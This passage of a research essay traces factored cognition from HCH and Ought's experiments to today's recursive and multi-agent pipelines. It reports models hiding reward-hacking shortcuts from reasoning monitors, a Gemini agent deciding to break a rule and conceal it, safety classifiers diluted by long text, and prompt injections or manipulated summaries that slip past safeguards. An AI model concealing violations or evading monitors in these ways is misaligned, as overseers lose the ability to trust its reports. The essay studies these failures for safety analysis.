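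MONA also needs an overseer with good foresight. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested how good it must be, using a small grid game. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with another box and collect the reward twice. Ordinary training produced this cheating in 91.5 percent of cases. MONA with perfect approval produced none, and the agent did the task properly 99.9 percent of the time. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a trained overseer, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath reached the same conclusion and attributed the result to too little training. It remains to be shown whether an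 imperfect overseer can support both safety and skill.

### When a grader can see the reasoning

Before sending a message or an answer, a present-day model writes out long reasoning, often called chain of thought, which has become the most closely studied kind of intermediate step. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, explains the interest. As the company scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents gamed their rewards in ways that were more complex and harder to detect, and reading their reasoning was a promising way to catch them.

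If developers then reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, they put pressure on that text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), measures the effect of direct pressure on the reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to gaming the reward became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with such shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

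As a rough calculation, suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as the telltale features did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 appeared in the reasoning and 11 didn't. At the end there would be 126, of which 80 appeared and 46 didn't. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth. Anyone who tracked only the terms would have seen a 61 percent drop and concluded that the problem was going away.

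Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the model stopped mentioning shortcuts in the other run because the grader could see its reasoning. The loan and chess experiments show that a reward for results can distort text that no grader looks at, so it is somewhat reassuring that the reward didn't reduce how often the model mentioned shortcuts in this run.

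How much a model leaves out may depend on how well it can control its own reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model that can keep a subject out of its reasoning may not do so unprompted, but the ability makes the subject's absence from the record less informative.

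Researchers can sometimes compare a model's written reasoning with signs of what happens inside it. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post, describes a case from the report Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words. On one task, the tool's output included guesses about what the grader would check, but the written reasoning contained no such guesses. The tool can misread a model, and a single case doesn't show how often such omissions occur. Still, this is the kind of omission Google's figures would lead us to expect, here in another company's model.

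These results all concern reasoning, which is private to a node. Messages between nodes are slightly more reliable, because a subagent's report has to contain something the orchestrator can use and so can't degrade as freely as the chess analyses did. But the loan summaries were also messages, and they were useful to the next step partly for the wrong reason.

### Who is able to read it

Users usually can't see the reasoning anyway. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's post from 2026, explains how OpenAI and Anthropic handle it. ChatGPT shows a summary, and the full text normally stays with OpenAI. Programs that connect to the models directly receive the full reasoning, but it is encrypted, so they can't read it. If they alter any of it, the provider's server rejects it.

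Providers send people encrypted reasoning they can't read for a practical reason. Some customers want the provider to store nothing, and some applications keep track of the conversation themselves. The application then has to send everything back at the next turn, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can continue from where it left off. Encryption lets the application do this without revealing the reasoning. The cryptographer suspects that the companies also want to protect sensitive information that the reasoning may include but the model would not put in an answer.

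This also breaks the first condition for an outside auditor, because the visible messages no longer carry everything that passes from one step to the next. The model's tenth turn can depend on text it wrote to itself at the third, and that text passes through the user's own computer in a form the user can't read. The provider can still read it all, so at best one company has the guarantee that HCH offered to anyone with access to the tree.

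HCH didn't show workers' thoughts either, but workers had little time to think between messages. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote far more text than they sent to each other, so agents like these are far from meeting Ought's condition that little should happen out of sight.

### What a transcript can still show

The record still has some value. A model will often write something down when it has no reason to hide it, and some do so even when they have a reason. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a Gemini 3 agent, built from an official Google tutorial, that got an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the model identified an explicit rule in its instructions and a way to comply with it, decided to break the rule, and considered how to keep this out of its reply. The reply concealed the violation, but anyone who read the reasoning would have caught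 it without special tools.

A confession in a transcript is therefore strong evidence of a shortcut, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that no shortcut was taken. By a rough estimate from Google's figures, a reader who caught every mention of a shortcut would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start of that training run and more than one in three by the end. These rates come from one small run and don't cover a model that plans something worse than a shortcut, which would have a stronger incentive to leave the plan out of its transcript. Under the original safety case, by contrast, the messages were supposed to leave no place where a bad plan could form.

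A transcript is still very useful for finding honest mistakes, such as the triple-counted YouTube views, because there is no reason to disguise them. It also lets people check individual claims, as Kim and colleagues did with a chess engine, and a true claim is useful even if the model's decision was based on something else.

To learn what actually influenced a decision, it helps to change something, as the loan researchers did. The transit officials could swap the names of two neighbourhoods in a subagent's report, leave the figures in place, and rerun the rest of the pipeline. If the recommendation followed the name instead of the figures, they would have found an influence that did not appear in any message. They would need many runs, because a model's answers vary, and they would have to think of the right thing to change.

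## Why did researchers stop imposing these restrictions?

Much of the debate about HCH depended on guesses about what people can do with a few minutes and a small piece of a problem. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments in which people worked this way. They are the most direct evidence of what working under the restrictions was like, although they tested only the limits on time and context.

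### Ten minutes each

Ben Goldhaber ran a project for Ought called Relay from September to November 2018. It used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that take both an idea and working code to solve. The first player read the puzzle, made notes in a shared document and started on the code. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of this took over, and so on until someone got the answer. The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for 48 hours and solved four of the 40 puzzles they started.

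The method had little chance of succeeding in Relay, so this result is not the clear failure it appears to be. Forty-eight hours spread over 40 puzzles is an average of 72 minutes each, which is within the 20 to 90 minutes that one player working alone would have needed. Even if handing work over had only doubled the time needed, many puzzles would have stayed unsolved. Players also differed greatly in skill, and some could not have solved these puzzles under any conditions.

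The handovers were still difficult. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that required no knowledge of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. HCH needs sub-questions of this kind. Relay's players sometimes produced them, but often tried to make progress themselves when preparing the next person's turn would have helped more.

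The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle and made substantial progress. But one line of their code handled the first digit of a number wrongly, and the mistake was still in the code by the last player's turn. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

Relay's players worked in a line and could read everything their predecessors had written. Ought also tested arranging the work as a tree, using a program called Mosaic. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds per node. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought thought the time pressure made the task harder than necessary, and became more hopeful about limiting how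 much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

Even a 400-character limit would have been looser than Christiano's argument required. It allows about 67 words, or 175 bits at the rate in Saunders's table, and Christiano considered 100 bits unsafe. Ought concluded only that splitting tasks seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and that its experiments had probably not yet reached the hard part.

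### One step of an argument

By October 2019, Ought had switched from having people split up the work of answering a question to having them split up the work of checking an expert's answer (Ought, 2019). More than 60 people were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on this, and judges could read 650 characters.

Evans (2020) announced the main published result in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The experiments used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then argued for the claim with quotes from the review and, in the larger version, with sub-claims that had their own quotes. A second expert added quotes against the claim.

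Each judge assessed a single step without seeing the review, such as how likely a sub-claim was given its quotes, or how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the group rejected the claim. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 51 arguments, 49 of which had enough judgments for the full analysis.

| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
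|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotes (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotes (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The improvement from 0.55 to 0.69 is about seven more correct verdicts out of 49. Ought also chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, separately for each depth. At depth 2, the best setting was roughly to follow the most sceptical judge and reject a step if that judge thought it less than 23 percent likely. When the median judge decided and the cut-off was 75 percent, accuracy fell back to 0.55. The cut-offs mattered this much because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

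Most of the gain came from showing the judges any quotes at all. A depth-1 argument has only one step, so it can't be divided among several people, and Ought says its results don't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1. The study therefore gives some evidence that short quotes help people judge a claim, but hardly any evidence that dividing an argument among several people helps.

A judge who sees only short quotes can reason well and still reach the wrong answer, even when the quotes are real. In one example, the false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes, taken from a review, called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". From these quotes alone, most people would think the claim more likely true than false. But the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of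 whom had finished college. Nobody could easily prove this with another short quote, because the clues were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

In other cases, the judges had the information they needed and still missed the problem. One argument was for the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Its sub-claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the sub-claims linked the excitement to the politics. Under one setting, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. This is discouraging for Christiano's defence against bad arguments, in which a node that sees only an outline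 judges whether the conclusion follows.

Ought described both the study and Relay as exploratory, and neither tested security. The experts who argued for false claims came closest to being attackers, but they only had to mislead a judge about a film, and nobody tried to make a judge stop cooperating. Ought also reported no comparison with judges who saw a whole depth-2 argument at once. So the experiments measured some of the drawbacks of small views, but not the protection that was supposed to justify them.

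Ought planned to use larger trees and longer texts. Years later, Wei Dai wrote in a comment on Evans's announcement that the results didn't seem conclusive and that he could find nothing newer. He asked whether this had been the last update, but nobody answered.

### The infinite bureaucracy

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the idea of splitting problems up. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide intellectual work. Supporters of HCH say that real bureaucracies suffer from office politics, which copies of one helpful person would avoid. Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats are already decent people trying to help. In his view, bureaucracies fail because even well-meaning people struggle to coordinate and to find clean boundaries between their tasks.

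A reader who had designed laser systems agreed. He wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with the laser is to change the software, or to notice that the customer needs something slightly different. If a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time, nobody would understand enough to see such solutions. This objection applies to bounded context in particular, since people who know a lot about each other's work can still divide tasks.

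Wentworth also cited Relay. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the puzzle alone. This account is second-hand, and Ought's write-up mentions no such person. But another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, had called that outcome plausible before anyone played. He had predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long with this method as with a single person, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. Shah was more optimistic about HCH than Wentworth, and Relay's failure gave him little reason to change his mind. He also recalled that Ought had deliberately picked the hardest cases.

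Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, who posts as stuhlmueller, objected to the form of Wentworth's criticism but didn't address the argument itself. Wentworth had labelled his post an uncharitable rant, and Stuhlmüller pointed out that such posts leave other people to correct the errors and work out a balanced view. Wentworth accepted this but thought publishing his intuitions was worth it. Wei Dai and Shah took up the argument.

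Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, argued that, in standard economic theories, most of the inefficiency in organisations comes from people having different interests. Identical helpers in a tree would share the same interests and provide unlimited free labour, so he saw no obvious reason why the tree should fail as companies do. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant agreed with him and described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they agreed that each would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. Everyone could then see from the price how much a risk mattered to the others, which they hadn't been able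 to learn from goodwill alone.

Shah pointed to two differences from human organisations. If every node is the same model, developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and every node will know it, whereas a company has to train each employee. After 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions per node, the result approximates a group of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, who could use methods unavailable to any human organisation. Wentworth accepted the first point, but said that if so much depended on it, it should be central to the proposals and somebody should test it. He rejected the second because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

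Today's pipelines partly support Shah's first point. One set of instructions reaches every copy of a model at once, and the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes show that a very large group of models can get something done. But those agents worked without HCH's restrictions, so their success doesn't address the case of the laser designer.

One of Wentworth's objections concerned safety. A node far down the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with a compelling argument attached. If the argument is persuasive enough, each node passes it up. In an exponentially large tree this will happen many times, and the messages that reach the top will be those most likely to persuade nodes to pass them on, whether or not they are true. This can happen without an attacker, even if every node means well. Christiano had identified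 the same danger in 2016. Bounding each node's context leaves less room for a false message to be persuasive, but it also gives the node less information to check the message against.

### From volunteers to a research assistant

By then, Ought had moved from people to language models. In its 2019 update, Ought mentioned an early attempt to have a model split questions automatically, which correctly answered 30 percent of a set of complex web questions. In 2022, Ought was running Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. An April 2022 post, *Elicit*, describes a system that runs combinations of small language-model tasks and had about 1,500 users a month, which rose to about 10,000 by August.

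To find out whether a medical study was double-blind, for instance, such a system might ask whether the participants were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos, and then whether a given paragraph says the study used a placebo. A model needs only that paragraph to answer the last question, and it marks the relevant words.

Ought explained the change in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from August 2022. In the human experiments, choosing a suitable task, such as reasoning about essays, exam questions or film reviews, had felt about as hard as choosing how to split it. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or the task was a poor test of it. The findings seemed "brittle" and unlikely to hold for whatever people eventually used such systems for. Building a product avoids the problem of choosing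 tasks because users bring their own.

Ought's explanation fits the results. In the film study, changing the cut-off erased the effect, and in Relay nobody could separate the problems caused by handovers from those caused by the players' lack of skill. But Ought gave this explanation while presenting its product, and said little in it about whether the human experiments had lowered its confidence in splitting tasks.

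Ought kept some of the four restrictions. Models replaced people, and the explanation of Elicit's safety doesn't mention pointers that keep hostile text away from its reader. But Ought still wanted readable steps, for the reasons it gave in its case for judging the process, and Stuhlmüller still wanted steps that don't share the larger context, though for a different reason than before. If a step sees only its own question and inputs, nothing else can have influenced its answer, so the visible record is complete. A paragraph from a scientific paper is short enough for this purpose but, by Christiano's estimates, too long to keep the node safe from what it reads.

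### What the restrictions cost

These drawbacks mattered under Christiano's standard, which was that a safe system should do a task about as well and as efficiently as any unsafe system people could build. Otherwise, he thought, competition would push people towards the unsafe one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* splits this standard into training competitiveness, which is whether developers can practically build a system with a given method, and performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system is good enough at its work.

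The restrictions can make a tree slower and less capable. If a tree needs 6 to 24 times as long as one person, its answers are expensive training data. But in iterated amplification, the distilled model then answers in a single step, so users don't have to wait for the tree. Pipelines that split tasks while in use lack this advantage because they make the extra calls every time someone asks a question. Distillation also can't restore an ability that the tree has lost. If nodes that see two words at a time translate badly, the model that learns from them will too.

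Evan Hubinger, who wrote that overview, gave up on the strictest restriction before pipelines were common. In a forum discussion from about August 2019, he wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed "unlikely to be competitive". He would have been glad if it worked, but expected that people would have to filter out strange inputs instead. He also expected the human to leave the process fairly quickly, because a person is mostly useful until the model learns to split tasks properly, after which it could consult copies of itself.

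Hubinger's remark is the clearest statement by anyone in the field that performance was a reason to abandon small views, but he made it in passing and gave no argument. The person he was talking to asked whether anyone had written the case up, and remembered Christiano as still evenly divided between the two kinds of overseer. Ought's timings support Hubinger's judgement about people. They don't show how much the same limits would hinder a language model, which can make thousands of calls without fatigue or hourly pay.

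Another exchange shows how closely competitiveness was tied to the safety argument. A defender of HCH said that people could keep it safe by telling the nodes not to run arbitrary programs. A critic answered that nodes with very small views might have no other way to do anything complex. The defender replied that this would make HCH uncompetitive rather than unsafe, and agreed that there were many good reasons to think it was uncompetitive. Both may be right, but a developer has to choose one system, and a tree that is safe only while it avoids the methods it needs for hard tasks would fail Christiano's own test.

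In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Hubinger proposed examining the nodes themselves instead of limiting what they read. He argued that the only way to verify how a model behaves is to test every input, whereas a property of its internal workings can be verified by inspecting the model. Engineers could test every input to a node that accepts only 10⁸ of them, but they would have to look inside a node that reads whole web pages. When asked how an overseer could be sure of finding every kind of attack this way, Hubinger said it was "still a very open question".

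### Other reasons, and how well the record supports them

The theory also stopped making progress. Christiano had withdrawn his claim that meta-execution could work on its own, and few people discussed it afterwards. Wentworth recalls that in the summer of 2019 he asked Christiano what the fallback would be if Ought's experiments failed, and that Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research. Wentworth thought Christiano had done so by 2022. This is good evidence that Christiano, the person most responsible for the restrictions, had moved on to other work. It is weaker evidence about why, because the only account comes from Wentworth, a critic who had expected the experiments to fail.

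Better models later made small views look unnecessary. A language model can now read an entire film review in one call and recognize that one of the "kids" had finished college. When one call can do the whole job, splitting it up adds expense and opportunities for error. In 2022, Ought acknowledged that using a larger model might be the best way to solve some of its product's problems, and worried about splitting tasks out of habit. But it also said that models were then barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers, so better models can't explain why Ought ended its human experiments around 2020. They probably explain why few people later wanted to return to such small pieces, though this is an inference from what models can do, not from anything builders have said about HCH.

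Another plausible reason is that the attacks Christiano feared, such as arguments from minds more powerful than ours, seemed remote. The language models of 2019 could hardly write a page of coherent argument. Ought's lists of lessons from its experiments cover time limits, software and teamwork, and don't mention hostile input. In the *AMA*, when a reader asked why the parts of Elicit wouldn't themselves be dangerous, Ought answered that smaller models have less room to scheme and that tasks are easier to specify. This answer concerned danger from inside the node, not from the text the node reads. Still, nobody wrote that they had dropped pointers because attacks were unlikely, and people often leave continuing worries out of progress reports.

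Most people who build pipelines now may never have decided to drop the restrictions. Ought noted in 2022 that other researchers were already breaking reasoning into separate steps without calling it factored cognition, Ought's name for solving problems in small, self-contained pieces. It hoped that developers would adopt its approach because it worked better for them, "not because it's safe". That was a sensible way to spread the method, but a developer who splits tasks to get better results will keep only the restrictions that improve results. Readable messages are likely to survive because they help with debugging. Pointers that stop a model from reading a document slow the product down and don't improve it when there is no attacker.

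## Why do current pipelines limit context again, and does that make them safer?

Pipelines have returned to small contexts because they improve results. A current model can hold several novels in its context, but it uses the text less reliably as the context grows, a problem researchers call "context rot". Many pipelines avoid it by giving each call a fresh context with only part of the material, which looks like a return to bounded context.

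### What a long input does to a model

When a language model produces the next word, it distributes its attention over everything in its context, and the shares add up to one. If s* is the model's score for the passage that contains the answer, and s₁, s₂ and so on are its scores for everything else, the passage gets the share

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

Suppose the right passage contributes 1 to this sum and a thousand unrelated words contribute 0.0001 each. The passage gets 1/1.1, or 91 percent, of the attention. If the context also includes a sentence that resembles the passage but gives a different answer, and that sentence also contributes 1, the passage's share falls to 1/2.1, or 48 percent.

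*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether models fail in this way. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code at the end. With random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence as padding, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B was still right at least 96 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens. Liu then padded the input with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river another code. Accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across five models, the attention left on the right sentence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in error, and length explained 2 to 8 percent. The models were small and the task was artificial. Liu also measured attention without altering it, so its link to error may not be causal.

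Length alone may also hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B's accuracy on one task fell by 59 percent from a baseline of 96 percent as the input grew, although its score for retrieving the relevant facts fell by only 8 percent. Some of the evidence comes from hiding the extra text from the model while leaving a gap in its place, and Liu found that the gap itself does damage. At 32,000 tokens, hiding the extra text lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible didn't lower it. But 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's score on exam questions from 59.1 to 36.0 percent, so Liu doesn't rule out that length hurts reasoning.

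Larger models have the problem too. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) covers models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but all got much worse as the tasks became harder.

### Safety checks on long texts

Dilution also affects the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 such classifiers. The classifiers caught 76 percent of the unsafe passages in inputs of about 250 words, but only 25 percent at 32,000 words. When the researchers filled the long input with copies of the unsafe passage, detection fell much less, from 85 to 68 percent, so most of the loss came from the surrounding harmless text.

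The remedy was to split the input into chunks and check each one. With chunk settings adjusted to the text's length, this improved the average result of six classifiers by 22 percent across five sets of tests. This result is the clearest evidence that smaller contexts can make a system safer.

However, this benefit works in the opposite way from the one Christiano wanted. Splitting text into chunks helps a classifier because an unsafe passage fills more of a chunk than of the full text. The classifier therefore has to see the whole passage, which no node in meta-execution may do. A classifier that read one word at a time would catch very little. Some known attacks spread harmful instructions over a long prompt, and each chunk of such a prompt might look harmless.

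### Summaries that drop the rules

An agent that works for hours fills its context with notes, files and results. The usual solution is compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compares five compaction methods, using four leading models on three sets of long tasks. None consistently beat the default, in which the model writes its own summary, and saving the full text to a file didn't help either. But compaction dropped some of the rules that the agent had no way to reread, even though it kept information that was still available on disk.

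Suppose a user begins a session by telling an agent not to email anyone outside the company. Four hours later, the agent's summary lists the files it changed and the tests that still fail, but omits the rule about email. The tests will show if the agent has forgotten something about the files, but nothing in the task reminds it of the rule. *Governance Decay* (2026) adds that an attacker can exploit this by influencing the summary so that it leaves out a legitimate rule.

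Here a smaller context makes the agent less safe. Fresh subagents carry the same risk, because each receives only the rules that the orchestrator passes on. The risk is smaller in HCH, because every copy of Hugh brings his own judgement to a question, even when the question leaves something out.

### A prompt in a variable

A developer can also keep a long text out of the model's context altogether. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that does this with a programming session, in which a model writes code, runs it and sees the output. Suppose a company wants to search 10,000 emails for all pairs of customers who reported the same fault. A recursive language model (RLM) would proceed roughly as follows.

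1. The system stores the emails in a variable. The top model call, the root, gets only their total length, a short prefix (the first few words) and instructions for reaching the rest.
2. The root writes code that cuts the text into pieces, for example at the start of each email.
3. The code sends the pieces to other model calls, the sub-calls, with a question such as "Which fault does each email report?" It stores the replies in new variables.
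4. The root prints some of the replies to check its progress. If the output is long, it sees only the beginning and the length.
5. The root writes more code until it has an answer, puts this in a variable marked as final, and the system returns the contents.

The answer can be longer than anything the root could write in a single reply, because code can assemble it from the sub-calls' replies. At recursion depth 1, sub-calls are ordinary model calls. At greater depths, a sub-call can open its own session and make further calls.

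The researchers tested this with GPT-5, a 2025 model, as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. In the OOLONG test, the answer depends on nearly every line of a 131,000-token text. The researchers adapted it into OOLONG-Pairs, whose questions are about pairs of entries, as in the email example. Its texts have only 32,000 tokens, which fit easily into GPT-5's 272,000-token context.

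| System | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM without sub-calls (depth 0) | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

More than half of the improvement on OOLONG-Pairs came from the variable and the code, without any sub-calls. On OOLONG, the variable alone lowered the score, and the improvement came from the sub-calls, because code can count lines but judging what a line means takes a model. The tests were small, with 50 tasks in OOLONG and 20 in OOLONG-Pairs, so the rise from 44 to 58 on OOLONG is equivalent to seven more correct answers. The average cost of a query rose from 14 to 51 cents on OOLONG and from 16 to 39 cents on OOLONG-Pairs.

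Deeper recursion doesn't help every model. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 32 at depth 3, because the model often made errors in its code and each sub-call could add more. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiment with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that going to depth 2 severely hurt performance. The models made redundant sub-calls and lost track of the required format.

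Models can also split a task badly, much as Relay's volunteers did. On a set of long mathematical problems, GPT-5.2 solved 26.0 percent alone and 5.6 percent as an RLM. After Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to break the problems down, it solved 32.0 percent.

### How close this comes to meta-execution

The variable serves much the same purpose as BLUE, Christiano's pointer to a new text. In both schemes, the top node starts without the text and can learn about it by asking others about parts of it. But an RLM's root has much more freedom to read the text directly. A node in meta-execution that opens a pointer finds a short message that may consist mostly of further pointers, whereas an RLM's root can print the raw text. The root also sees the prefix before it decides anything, and whoever wrote the first email chose those words. The system shortens each printout, but the root can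 keep printing until its context is full.

The sub-calls read large, raw slices. According to the root's instructions, a sub-call can take about 500,000 characters, and the root is advised "don't be afraid to put a lot of context into them". That is roughly 80,000 words, or more than 2,000 times the amount that Christiano already considered unsafe. Without a warning to pack about 200,000 characters into each call, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for simple tasks. The developers therefore have a cost incentive to use large pieces, while meta-execution needed the smallest pieces that would still do the job.

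The replies are just as unrestricted. A sub-call can return text of any length and wording, without meta-execution's random phrasing or yes-or-no questions, and the root can print it or feed it to another call. A prompt injection is text written so that a model will take it as an instruction. If one of the 10,000 emails contains one, the sub-call that reads the email may repeat the instruction in its reply and pass it to the root.

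Unlike the messages in meta-execution, an RLM's variables can change as it runs. The root writes the code that changes them, so whoever misleads the root has some control over a running program.

Zhang and colleagues designed RLMs to handle long texts and don't present the variable as a defence. They describe guardrails for such systems as "highly underexplored".

### What the recursion theorem allows

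*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves how much computing power a model can gain by calling itself. In the paper's basic scheme, each call works in a fresh context and returns only its answer. Calls waiting for an answer stay in storage, where the active call can't see them.

Let n be the length of the input, and let S(n), the local space, be the length of the longest context that any call uses. Then for any S(n) ≥ n,

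TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞).

O(S(n)) means "at most a constant multiple of S(n)". The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set of problems that a recursive model can solve with contexts of length O(S(n)), with no limit on how deeply the calls nest or how much text they write in total. So a recursive model with contexts of that length can solve every problem on the left side. Without recursion, a model with the same context length can solve only problems that take up to roughly S(n)² steps.

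Each call handles one small part of a computation. To find what a computer's memory holds at position p after step t, a call can use further calls to find what the nearby positions held after step t − 1. It has to keep only the input, p and t. Doubling the number of steps adds one binary digit to t, so t needs only 40 digits for a computation of a trillion steps. This method takes more time, because the calls may nest exponentially deep and repeat each other's work.

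The theorem supports part of premise 2 of the safety case, that large tasks can break down into small inputs. No worker has to hold a long computation in mind. This is a strong answer to the worry that short-lived workers could never finish a long piece of reasoning, at least for tasks with an explicit procedure.

But S(n) is at least n, so a call's context may hold the entire input, and in the proof every context does. Yang, Srebro and Li point out that recursion can't make a context shorter than the text a call has to read. In their experiments, they trained a small model to solve logic puzzles by recursion, and the system also placed the original puzzle in front of every sub-call. The model solved 64 percent of puzzles harder than any in its training, while the best of the larger models they compared it with solved 52.9 percent.

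Every node in the theorem's construction may read the whole input, even if it is a hostile letter. Christiano's security argument forbids this, because an attack would be in the input. The theorem shows that workers need little scratch paper, not that they can manage with little reading, as meta-execution requires. The person in Christiano's example who has to hear a whole string to recall its random value could work under the theorem's rules but not under meta-execution's.

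The theorem also depends on deep recursion. With a fixed limit on depth, recursion can do no more than summarising can. RLMs of depth 3 did much better than compaction in practice, but the theorem doesn't settle that comparison, because it assumes that the input fits into the context, whereas RLMs keep most of the input outside the context.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping calls separate also rules out shortcuts that depend on seeing all the earlier work, such as copying a nearby number that happened to match the answer throughout training. The benefit is small on familiar cases and large on cases unlike the training examples. In an earlier test with Go on a 4×4 board, a recursive model reproduced 38.5 percent of searches that were longer than any it had trained on, while a model that wrote everything into one context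 reproduced 1.0 percent.

That gives premise 1 some support, since a node that ignores irrelevant context should behave more predictably in new situations. It does not protect against hostile text inside the node's own question.

### A research system with files and memory

Systems in everyday use are less strict than either the theorem or the RLM. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one of them, the Research feature of its assistant Claude, as of mid-2025. The programmer Willison (2025) had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the trouble, but wrote that this account convinced him that it was.

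When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens, which could include the plan. It then starts usually three to five subagents and gives each a goal, an output format, advice on sources and tools, and a boundary for its task. The subagents search the web in separate contexts, judge what they find and report back. The lead agent can start more of them if something is missing. Finally, another agent reads the documents and the report and adds citations.

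With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In a related analysis of a web-search test, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the differences in performance. This suggests that much of the gain comes from using more tokens. Separate contexts matter largely because they allow the system to do that.

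Anthropic also recommends letting subagents save their results as files and send the lead agent a short reference, or pointer, instead of the text. This is meant to save tokens and avoid a "game of telephone", in which each retelling loses information. A lead agent that doesn't open the file is less exposed to whatever the subagent found on the web. But the agent can still open it, and the file preserves any hostile wording unchanged. The files and the memory are also the kind of shared storage that Ought left out of HCH.

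The early problems were mostly failures to divide the work. When the lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Each subagent had interpreted its instructions reasonably. Anthropic responded with longer instructions, giving nodes more context to improve performance.

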